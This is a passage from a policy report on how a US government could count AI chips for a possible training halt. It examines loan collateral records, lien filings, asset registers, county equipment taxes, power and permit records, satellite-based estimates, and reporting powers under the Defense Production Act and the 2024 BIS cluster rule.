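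CoreWeave's lenders should have a list of racks and may have a list of individual GPUs. The clause on serial numbers doesn't require an address, but CoreWeave must try to get each data center's landlord to sign an agreement about access to the collateral, so the lenders will have a file of the buildings involved. The contract also has standard forms for installation and operating reports. The list of racks shouldn't go out of date too quickly, because the borrower's permission to sell worn-out or surplus property freely doesn't cover GPU servers.

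An older CoreWeave loan, from May 2024, gives lenders further ways to check. CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) requires the borrower's chief financial officer to certify regularly that the borrower or an approved affiliate owns all the GPU clusters. The lenders' representative can send people to inspect the properties. The borrower must also report any damage or loss above $75 million, or about 1,500 to 2,100 GPUs at $35,000 to $50,000 each, so a smaller loss might go unreported under that clause.

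Another CoreWeave loan document links "Dell GPU Servers" to a contract with OpenAI. This document is unusually useful for a census because it identifies the servers' manufacturer and user as well as their owner.

Outsiders can read these contracts because CoreWeave files them with the SEC, but it may remove confidential details first. In the May contract, it blacked out the names of the companies that might supply the list of individual GPUs. The serial numbers go to the lenders, not the SEC. A government could ask the administering bank for them instead of CoreWeave, then compare the bank's copy with CoreWeave's inventory. It would still have to check where the GPUs are, since the May loan can also involve Canadian subsidiaries.

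### State lien filings

A lender usually also files a financing statement with a state government to warn other lenders of its claim on the borrower's property. Anyone can search these statements by the borrower's name. The Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that states have adopted with small variations, requires only that the statement name the borrower and the lender and describe the collateral.

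That description can be as short as "all assets". Some lenders attach a list of equipment with serial numbers, especially when financing particular machines, but the law generally doesn't require one for servers. For a registered company, the lender files in the state where the company is organized, which may not be where the machines are. The borrower in the May loan is a Delaware company, so the main filing belongs in Delaware even if every rack is in Texas.

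Lien filings are better for finding owners than for counting chips. In states that allow searches by lender, searching for a lender known to finance GPUs could reveal borrowers that have never appeared in the press. Owners that paid cash won't appear in the filings. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their chips from their own earnings and from ordinary corporate bonds, neither of which requires listing servers as collateral.

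### Private owners and financing vehicles

Private companies generally don't have to file annual reports with the SEC. CoreWeave was private until March 2025, so it had built a fleet of 250,000 GPUs before it filed its first annual report. Its S-1 disclosed the totals for the previous three years at once. Epoch can't break down about a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity by owner. Dozens of smaller GPU clouds probably own much of that, many of them outside the United States.

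Servers legally owned by a financing vehicle still appear in the parent company's accounts if the parent controls the vehicle, as CoreWeave controls the borrower in the May loan. If outside investors control the vehicle, the parent may report only an investment or a lease.

At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site. Epoch assigns chips to companies informally and warns readers not to treat its figures as a guide to financial assets. This informal method works for comparing the computing power of large companies, but a halt order has to name the right legal entity.

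### Audits and fixed-asset registers

Audited accounts are not a reliable count of a company's chips. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to mislead investors. A common starting point for that threshold is 5 percent of pre-tax profit. For a company with $100 billion in pre-tax profit, that is $5 billion, or 100,000 GPUs at $50,000 each. Auditors use lower limits when they test individual accounts, but they still test dollar amounts. The GPU and megawatt figures in an annual report are normally outside the audited statements.

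The fixed-asset register, a company's internal list of its long-lived property, contains the detail. A good entry for the Virginia server would give its description, serial number, cost, date of first use, building and current status, which is almost everything a census needs. The register also includes chips a company designed for itself, such as Google's TPUs, because Google has to account for what it paid for them. The five hyperscalers' registers could cover about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, including chips abroad that a US census would leave out.

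Asset registers vary in quality. One company may list every server, while another enters "GPU cluster, phase 2" as a single $400 million asset. The recorded location may be an accounting code that nobody updated when the machines moved. Rented machines may be in a separate lease file, and a company can forget to remove scrapped equipment from the register.

The company keeps the register, and the auditor tests a sample of it. The auditor checks that listed assets exist by picking entries and looking for the machines, and checks that the list is complete by picking machines in the building and looking for their entries. Auditors usually worry more about assets that don't exist, since those make a company look richer than it is. In a halt census, the greater concern is that an owner has left chips off the list. A government with access to the auditor's working papers would have evidence that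 someone had seen some of the machines, but it would need to do many more checks that start from machines on the data-center floor.

An owner has some reason to keep its machines on the register, because depreciation lowers its taxable profit. But it can also have a reason to leave them off if the county taxes equipment by value and uses the register to calculate the tax.

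## What local tax, power and building records show

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and Loudoun County, west of Washington, D.C., taxes the machines inside its data centers every year. If the Virginia server is there, its owner has to declare it to the county. That declaration is tied to a location, unlike invoices and company accounts.

### What an owner declares to the county

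By March 1 each year, taxpayers in Loudoun County must declare the business equipment they had in the county on January 1. Since 2026, they have had to total the cost of their data-center computers by year of purchase, for the latest year and the five years before it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The county also requires an asset list with purchase dates, descriptions and original costs, and the lessor's name and address for leased equipment.

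Neighboring Prince William County's *2026 Business Tangible Property Return* (2026) is similar. Businesses must file a separate form for each location, so each property list has an address. Owners must report computers even after writing them off completely in their accounts. Leasing companies file their own returns, which must identify the customer and the equipment's location. But the form has no field for a chip's model or serial number, and the computer category also includes storage, network cards and printers.

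How much an owner could save by leaving machines out depends on their age. Prince William assesses a computer at 50 percent of its cost in the first year, then 35, 20, 10 and finally 5 percent. Prince William County's *Revenues* (2026) gives a tax rate of $4.50 per $100 of assessed value for 2026, so a $300,000 server costs its owner:

**$300,000 × 0.50 × 0.045 = $6,750 in the first year**

An owner of 10,000 new servers would owe $67.5 million in tax in the first year, or $6,750 per server. From the fifth year on, the tax is $675 per server a year. The large first-year bill gives the owner a reason to underreport, though filing a false return is a crime in Virginia.

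The declared cost and purchase year allow a rough estimate of the type and number of chips. If an owner declares $3 billion of computers bought in 2025 at one address, and they are mostly AI racks, they could include up to 60,000 Blackwell GPUs at $50,000 each. But the declared cost can be too low. One large operator in Loudoun listed supplier rebates as assets with negative values, and state guidance now lets rebates reduce the declared cost if they meet certain conditions.

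The returns also go out of date quickly, because a server that arrives on January 2 doesn't have to appear until the following year. If a county's AI capacity grew as fast as the world's did in the year to mid-2026, the January list would cover less than half of what was there by December.

### What the public can see

Outsiders can't read these returns. The Code of Virginia's *Secrecy of information; penalties* makes it a misdemeanor for tax officials to disclose a company's property. The exceptions include court orders, information required for building permits, and statistics that don't identify a taxpayer. Officials may also share returns with other Virginia agencies as part of their duties. The law allows exchanges with federal tax officials, but that clause seems to concern taxes the state administers, and counties administer this one. A federal census would probably need a court order,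 another law, or copies from the owners.

County totals are public but don't separate AI chips from other computers. Prince William County's *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report 2024* (2025) lists $123.9 million in tax paid by data centers on computer equipment. At the tax rate of $3.70 per $100 of assessed value, the equipment was assessed at about $3.35 billion. If the county assessed equipment at the same percentages of original cost as it does now, the equipment had cost at least $6.7 billion. That would buy more than 20,000 eight-GPU servers, but much of the equipment was probably not for AI.

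### Tenants who don't file

The tax file is most reliable when one company owns all the machines in a building. In a colocation data center, which rents space and power to many companies, each tenant has to declare its own equipment. Loudoun tax officials Williams and Rivard report in *Taxation of Data Centers* (2023) that tenants don't always register or file. Some also sublet part of their power to another company, which puts its own machines in the tenant's cage. The officials find these subtenants very hard to identify.

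Building owners resist sharing tenant lists, citing nondisclosure agreements. Even the building's owner can be unclear, because investors often buy the limited liability company that holds the property rather than the property itself, so the name in the land records stays the same. Officials sometimes find the new owner only through a changed mailing address for the tax bill.

Local officials in Virginia can demand business records from taxpayers and third parties for the current year and the three before it, and Loudoun has successfully summoned one large data-center operator. The *Penalties* section of the Code of Virginia covers people who refuse to show taxable property to the commissioner of the revenue, the county's tax assessor. A county official therefore has some authority to see the machines, though only to assess the tax.

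### States without an equipment tax

About a dozen states have no general property tax on business equipment, including Ohio, Illinois, Iowa, New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and, since 2024, Wisconsin. Equipment tax records therefore don't cover some of the largest AI sites, such as Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Texas taxes equipment, but local governments often grant abatements. The abatement agreements can be useful public records, and Epoch AI has used one to research a Crusoe data center.

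Virginia exempts qualifying data-center equipment from sales tax. Operators that claim the exemption must report their investment, jobs, wages, qualifying expenses and tax savings every year. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership received 56 of these reports for fiscal 2024. The qualifying expenses should be mostly equipment, because the exemption doesn't cover general building improvements or separately sold software, but operators don't have to report the number of chips.

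Texas publishes a list of data centers registered for its sales-tax exemption. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, from Infrastructure Research, cites the entry for Galaxy Helios II LLC, which shows how the list can connect a data center to a legal entity. Ohio has also granted sales-tax exemptions in return for investment and payroll commitments, so the state may have a file on a site there even without an equipment tax. These files are more useful for finding sites and owners than for counting chips.

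### Utility agreements, meters and generator permits

A data center can avoid an equipment tax by locating in another state, but it still needs electricity. Before connecting a large site, a utility normally signs an agreement that identifies the customer, the connection point and the maximum load, and often includes a schedule for increasing that load. The customer may be a landlord rather than the owner of the chips.

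Connection requests overstate future construction because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new customers to tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state. Signed agreements are better evidence, but they specify a maximum power draw that the site may take years to reach.

The utility's meter records actual electricity use, typically at least hourly, but utilities usually keep individual customers' readings confidential. The readings can also miss power generated on site or nearby. xAI installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi for Colossus 2, its data center in Memphis, so a Memphis utility's meter would not capture all the site's power.

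Air-quality permits cover such turbines and diesel backup generators. The permits are often public and give the number and capacity of the machines. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists several California registers of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, backup capacity often matches a data center's peak power, but some of the largest AI sites have much less. An analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate the power of those sites.

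### The federal energy survey

In March 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, began surveying data centers' electricity use. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. Each company was to report on at least one data center, including its electricity consumption and some information about its servers, so a company with several data centers could report on only one.

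Participation in these pilot studies was voluntary. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published the agency's plan to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were to finish by September 30. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires 60 days of public comment and then another 30. If the agency waited until October to propose the survey, the survey was unlikely to take effect before the end of December.

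EIA has reason to be careful about procedure. In 2024 it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners and stopped after two of them sued, Laila Kearney reported for Reuters. A mandatory data center survey would help a census find sites, especially if it kept the pilots' definition, which EIA says includes separate parts of larger buildings. The survey would still need a question about accelerators to give a chip count.

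### From megawatts to chips

CoreWeave's power capacity gave an estimate of its GPUs, and the same calculation works for a single site:

**Number of chips = power available to computing equipment ÷ power per installed chip**

An estimate of power per installed chip has to include a share of the power used by the server and the network. Nvidia rates an eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts per GPU.

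IT power is the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for others, unless it has better evidence. A 1,000-megawatt connection therefore supports about 833 megawatts of computing equipment at a hyperscaler's site and about 714 megawatts elsewhere.

Colossus 2 is a useful example because its owner has disclosed chip counts. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) bases this on SpaceX's S-1, which describes three phases:

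| Epoch AI's date for the phase | Chips | Server power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300s | More than 400 MW |

The total is at least 440,000 GPUs and about 830 megawatts. Adding 14 percent gives 946 megawatts, or 2,150 watts per GPU. Dividing 946 megawatts by 2,150 watts gives 440,000, but this doesn't confirm SpaceX's number, because the 946 megawatts was calculated from it.

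The cooling equipment and turbines are a better check on the GPU count. Epoch AI estimates that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900. At 2,150 watts per GPU, that is enough for 395,000 or 419,000 GPUs, 5 to 10 percent below the disclosed total. This check matters most for the third phase, which the S-1 described as the next expansion. Epoch AI concluded from this equipment that the expansion had happened by June.

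The 14 percent also depends on what SpaceX meant by "compute power." Epoch AI takes it to mean the GPU servers alone. If SpaceX's figure already included the rest of the computing equipment, the site's IT power was 830 megawatts, and dividing 946 megawatts by the correct power per chip would overcount the GPUs by about 60,000.

### How chip type and installation change the answer

The same 946 megawatts could support very different numbers of chips. The GB200 and GB300 figures below come from the first two phases of Colossus 2, with 14 percent added.

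| Chip | Watts per installed chip | Fully installed | 75% installed | 50% installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,450 | 652,000 | 489,000 | 326,000 |
| GB200 | 2,180 | 434,000 | 325,000 | 217,000 |
| GB300 | 2,280 | 415,000 | 311,000 | 207,000 |

A site full of H100s would have 50 percent more chips than one full of GB200s but about 40 percent less computing capacity. How full the site is matters even more, and power capacity alone doesn't show that.

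An analyst who assumes the wrong chip can overestimate a data center's computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more than the 946 at Colossus 2. The campus uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, and Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 818,000 H100e. Assuming GB200s instead would give about 1.2 million, nearly 50 percent too high.

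A meter reading adds another uncertainty, because data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity. If a site draws 900 megawatts on average and its peak power is 1.4 times its IT power, its IT capacity is between 804 and 1,071 megawatts, enough for 374,000 to 498,000 GPUs at 2,150 watts each. During a halt, the reading could fall sharply even if all the chips stayed in the building.

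These estimates also need frequent updates. Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on November 27, 2026. By November 30, it had raised the figure to 1,246 megawatts and about 1.48 million H100e, which suggests roughly 580,000 GPUs. The owner almost certainly did not install 300 megawatts of equipment in three days, so the earlier figure must have been out of date for a while.

### Satellite images and construction permits

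Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements, databases and satellite images. In the images, it looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Older images show when construction began and when the roofs went on. Permits can show the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings.

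Epoch AI estimates IT power by counting cooling units and measuring features such as their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products converts these counts and measurements into cooling capacity. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, the estimate was 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

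The method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first treated the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The coolers were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model.

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 500 megawatts, that range is 357 to 700 megawatts, or about 166,000 to 326,000 GPUs at 2,150 watts each. A mistake about the chip type or the fraction installed would widen the range. Comparing several sources can narrow it. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

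The database grew from 13 sites in November 2025 to 99 a year later, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. As of November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. If all of that capacity were in the United States, and the United States had 72 percent of the world total, the database would cover about 62 percent of American capacity. The actual share is lower because some sites are abroad, including two large ones in Malaysia.

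### Ordinary computing, empty halls and stored chips

Local building records are more complete than Epoch AI's list, but they also include data centers used for ordinary computing. At the start of 2024, Prince William County had 44 finished data-center buildings with an estimated 1,262 megawatts. That would be enough for 870,000 H100s at 1,450 watts each. Meta hoped to have fewer than that by the end of the year, so most of the power must have been for other machines.

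Some of the county's megawatt figures are estimates. When the county lacks direct information, it may count the backup generators on building plans. It doesn't track capacity for 15 buildings whose tenants install their own power and cooling equipment. The 400 megawatts attributed to them come from multiplying their floor area by 175 watts per square foot.

A data center hall can look the same from above whether it is empty or full. In January 2026, Colossus 2 had new coolers, batteries and turbines, but Epoch AI kept its estimate at 278,000 H100e, the figure for the first phase, until April. Counting every new cooler as running would have overestimated the number of chips. Drone and thermal images can help by showing heat from operating equipment.

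Satellite images can also miss data centers whose cooling equipment isn't visible from above. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Chips in storage are even harder to find because they need no cooling and little power. Ten thousand GPUs, at 72 per rack, fill only 139 racks, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Equipment tax returns could reveal some stored chips if a data-center operator owns them, but a distributor's stock for sale generally doesn't belong on the same return.

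Small sites can also hold a lot of chips. Epoch AI's threshold for including American sites is roughly 100 megawatts of planned IT power, enough for about 46,000 Blackwell GPUs. It makes some exceptions, including a site in Atlanta where xAI has 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data lists the site's power as 17.3 megawatts. The building belongs to QTS, a company that rents out data-center space, so its property records would lead to QTS rather than xAI.

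## What the government can require owners to report

Tax returns, permits and satellite images can narrow down how many chips a building holds, but the owner already knows the number. The federal government came closest to requiring owners to report it with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025.

### The 2023 order

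Section 4.2 of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), as archived by AGORA, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from two groups. Companies developing the most capable AI models had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The cluster reports would have given a chip census the owner and site, but not the type or number of chips.

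Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were all in one data center and could together perform, in theory, 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines also had to be connected, directly or through other machines, by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second.

The order didn't specify the bit length of an operation. Unlike TPP, a plain count of operations doesn't correct for bit length, so the number of chips that reach the threshold depends on the number format:

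| Chip | Chips needed, 16-bit operations | Chips needed, 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About 101,000 | About 51,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 44,000 | About 22,000 |

Developers have mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers, so the first column is probably the fairer reading, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would certainly have chosen it.

Another clause required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report the identity of any foreign person who used their machines to train a very large model. That came closer than any export rule to covering a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. But the clause used the same cluster threshold, and 10,000 H100s alone would have had only a tenth of the required capacity.

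### What companies reported

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order (Federal Register, 2024). The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the order. A cloud company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own may not have received it.

The answers are confidential, and BIS hasn't published which companies responded or how many clusters they listed. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* names OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the companies the requirement would likely affect. It also quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who said the survey was about training runs and safety data.

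Owners may have had almost no clusters to report. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs across all its sites at the end of 2023, about half the number of H100s that a single data center needed to reach the reporting threshold under the 16-bit reading. Eight months later, BIS still estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The order is a useful legal precedent, but it probably revealed little about how many chips owners had.

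### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the one-time survey with quarterly reports. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would have covered a Shenzhen company's Texas subsidiary. It would also have covered an American company's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which would have to be excluded from a count of chips in the United States.

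BIS kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that the count should exclude sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some zeros and roughly doubles its advertised speed. The new definition no longer required the machines to be in a single data center, so several buildings with fast enough links between them could have counted as one cluster.

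Under the rule, a company planning to open a cluster of 50,000 B200s in Virginia in September would have had to email BIS by April 15, because each quarterly notice had to cover the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to fix any incomplete answers, and BIS could have asked for clarifications within another seven days. BIS could therefore have known about the cluster months before it started running, which no tax return or company report would have made possible. After its last notice, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

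The draft rule was a weak source for a census because it didn't require BIS to ask about the location of a cluster or the chips in it. The four required topics were training activities, ownership of model weights, safety tests, and other matters of model safety or national security. BIS could have added questions about location and chips, and the order told it to collect locations.

The other weakness was the list of activities that triggered a report. The order covered people who "possess" a cluster, while the rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that already had its cluster and wasn't expanding it could have argued it had nothing to report. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests the agency meant to include such companies, so this may have been a drafting mistake.

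### After the revocation

BIS doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as a proposal in November 2024, two months before Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order telling agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. To revive the rule, BIS would at least need a new legal explanation, because it had relied partly on the revoked order.

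There seems to be no public account of what BIS did with the survey answers. A statute protects the companies' confidentiality, so revoking the order didn't remove that protection. The answers would be of little use now because most U.S. computing capacity reached the market after BIS sent the survey.

The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect these reports, but it did not remove the legal authority to require them. That authority comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and support industry for national defense. The older Executive Order 13603 delegated the relevant authority to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS. BIS could therefore send a chip survey without a new executive order on AI.

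### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

The DPA lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person when necessary or appropriate to carry out the act. This power expressly covers studies of what American industry can do for national defense. The government can also inspect "premises or property", take sworn testimony and require people to keep records. It could therefore use a survey to collect all four parts of a census entry (owner, site, chip model and number), and inspectors could check some of the answers on site.

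BIS could also send the survey to server makers, which have shipment files, and to the banks that hold serial numbers for CoreWeave's loans, because "any person" includes them. Surveying a few dozen such companies would be easier than finding every owner first.

BIS could also survey owners quickly, because it has a standing clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act for industry surveys. In 2024 it planned to use that clearance for the cluster reports. Without it, a new survey would normally need two rounds of public comment, as does the mandatory energy survey of data centers now in preparation. The clearance has to be current, because otherwise the act protects companies from penalties for ignoring the survey. If BIS took 88 days to prepare a survey, as in 2024, and allowed 30 days for answers, it would have its first results in about four months. It could have them in little more than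 a month if the questionnaire were already written.

The penalties for refusing to provide information are weak. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is one-thirtieth of the price of the Virginia server. A person who willfully refuses can also go to prison for up to a year, which executives would take more seriously. A court can also order a company to comply with a subpoena. Lying is riskier, because a separate law punishes knowingly false statements to a federal agency with up to five years in prison.

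The survey power may also be about to expire. Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include the survey provision among the four exceptions. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but an August 2 draft, Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved that date to December 11. Trump signed the resulting act on September 2, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), which describes it as extending various expiring authorities. So in early December, BIS could almost certainly still send a mandatory survey, but it might have only days left to do so.

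Congress will probably renew the law, as it has at least 53 times since 1950. But it let the law lapse for about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The December deadline is also the deadline for funding the government, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted either a large year-end package or another short extension into early 2027. If a halt began during a lapse, the government would lack its best means of finding the chips.

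### Subpoenas, customs audits and special reports

BIS can also demand records when it investigates violations of export controls. It could have used a subpoena to get Lenovo's file on Alan Hao Hsu, whose first purchase looked like a domestic sale. The criminal penalties for willful export violations are much higher than under the DPA, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But a subpoena has to relate to the export laws. BIS could use one to follow up on a suspicious buyer in Houston, but it would have trouble justifying a subpoena to Google for an inventory of TPUs that have never left Iowa.

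Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can demand the records importers must keep. It usually allows about 30 days to answer a simple request, while a full audit takes months. The commercial invoice should list the model and number of units, but it is harder for CBP to learn where the chips are installed. CBP has a good reason to ask for the location if the importer claimed a tariff exemption for a US data center, but not if the shipment is a rack of Blackwell chips that needs no exemption.

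An importer that willfully withholds required entry records can owe up to $100,000 per shipment, or 75 percent of the goods' value if that is less. For the Virginia server, the penalty would be $100,000, ten times the maximum fine under the DPA. For importers, customs audits are therefore a stronger threat than a BIS survey, but they can't reach a company that bought its servers from another company's American subsidiary.

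The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to study partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. A study of competition in cloud computing could plausibly include questions about chips and sites. But this would be a slow and indirect way to prepare for a halt, and the FTC would have to explain how the addresses were relevant to competition.

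### Laws, bills and voluntary reports in 2026

No federal or state law in force in early December 2026 seems to require owners to report all their AI chips in the United States. The nearest thing is the national total of H200s that applicants certify when they seek licenses to export to China, which doesn't identify owners or addresses. California's law on frontier AI developers, in effect since January 2026, requires safety plans and incident reports from the companies that train the largest models, but not a hardware inventory.

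The pending DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the DPA to September 30, 2031, and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000, a third of the price of one server. It would also stop the government from using the DPA to collect sensitive personal information, which a list of chips shouldn't contain. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed the same new expiry date without the other changes.

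The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. The bill used the same categories as existing export law, so it did not cover the Virginia server. A version that also covered domestic sales would be very useful for a census of chips.

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that as of July 2026 Trump had not invoked the DPA to regulate AI, although he had used it for minerals and energy, and that his administration described the provisions of his cybersecurity order as voluntary. It also reports that companies still feel considerable pressure to cooperate. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Meta own most of the chips, and they might well provide an inventory if asked privately. An owner with something to hide would be much less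 likely to provide one, and no owner would face a penalty for leaving a building out.

| Power | Status, early December 2026 | Census entries it can obtain | Speed | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA survey | In force until December 11 unless Congress extends it | Owner, site, model and number | One to four months | $10,000 fine or a year in prison, or both |
| Export-control subpoena | In force | All four, in an export investigation | Weeks per company | A court order to comply |
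| Customs demand or audit | In force | Importer, model and number; sometimes the site | About 30 days for documents, months for an audit | Up to $100,000 per shipment |
| FTC special report | In force | All four, if relevant to the study | Months | Daily fines |
| 2024 cluster rule | Proposal, apparently abandoned | Owner; the rest depends on BIS's questions | Quarterly notices, then 30 days for answers | As for a DPA survey |
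| H.R. 7688 | Bill | No new entries | No change | Would raise the DPA fine to $100,000 |

### Objections to a domestic register

Axios reports that many Republicans and companies regarded Biden's use of the DPA as an overreach. The act is meant to prepare industry to supply the military and protect critical infrastructure, and its link to commercial data centers is not obvious. BIS argued in 2024 that defense contractors would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know which companies had the hardware to build them. That argument is fairly strong for an occasional survey, because Congress specifically authorized studies of industrial capacity. The act also calls for checking that no other agency already has adequate data, which would be easy to show given the gaps in customs and tax records.

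The argument gets weaker if the government collects the information in order to stop companies from training models. The survey provision doesn't authorize a halt, and a court could decide that a census for that purpose has little to do with carrying out the DPA. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so BIS can't count on courts to accept its interpretation. It would be safest for Congress to pass a short law requiring the reports. Without one, the government could still defend a survey of national computing capacity, provided that it used the answers for that purpose.

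The reporting burden is a weaker objection, at least for large owners. BIS estimated that its rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, including time spent on questions about models that a chip census could skip. By comparison, a cluster of 44,000 B200s, just large enough to require a report, would cost about $2.2 billion at $50,000 per GPU.

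More companies would exceed the reporting threshold now, though they are still some of the richest in the world. The sites in Epoch AI's database average about 160 megawatts of IT power, and 95 megawatts is enough for a reportable cluster of B200s.

The high threshold keeps the cost of reporting down, but it also leaves some chips unreported. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers would have 400,000 and nothing to report under the 16-bit reading. xAI's site in Atlanta, with 11,000 H100s, would also be far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^19 operations per second would cover clusters of about 10,000 H100s or 4,400 B200s, but many more owners would have to file. A better rule for a census might be to add up all of an owner's chips before applying the threshold, so that dividing them among buildings would make no difference.

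In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Critics of these thresholds often argue that the computing used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. That objection is reasonable for reports on models, but it matters much less for a census of hardware, because the government is trying to count computing capacity itself.

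Companies also worry about trade secrets. A rival would learn a lot from knowing how many Blackwell chips Meta plans to install in the next six months. The DPA prohibits the government from disclosing confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. Officials who break this rule face a fine of up to $10,000, which is tiny compared with the value of the information, though H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum to $100,000. The exception is broad, and companies would have to trust the president to use it carefully. Still, counties and CBP already hold sensitive records about the same machines under secrecy laws.

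The hardest objection to answer is the security risk of putting every site in one list. A foreign government could use the list to choose targets for sabotage or hacking, and BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" when it asked for advice on storing it. Listing the largest sites' addresses adds little risk because Epoch AI already publishes a map of 99 data centers with estimates of their power. But a complete list would also expose exact chip counts and smaller sites that nobody has publicized.

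The 2024 rule would have added to this risk by collecting descriptions of companies' physical security and cybersecurity through the same process. A census doesn't need those descriptions, and leaving them out would make a stolen copy much less useful to an attacker. BIS could also keep the addresses in a separate offline file and give most officials only totals by owner and state. Inspectors would eventually need the addresses, so some of the risk would remain.

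## Combining the records into a count

A government with all of these records would still need a way to combine them. The most detailed published plan is part of a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers such AI a threat to human survival. They concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet.

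### The 2025 draft agreement

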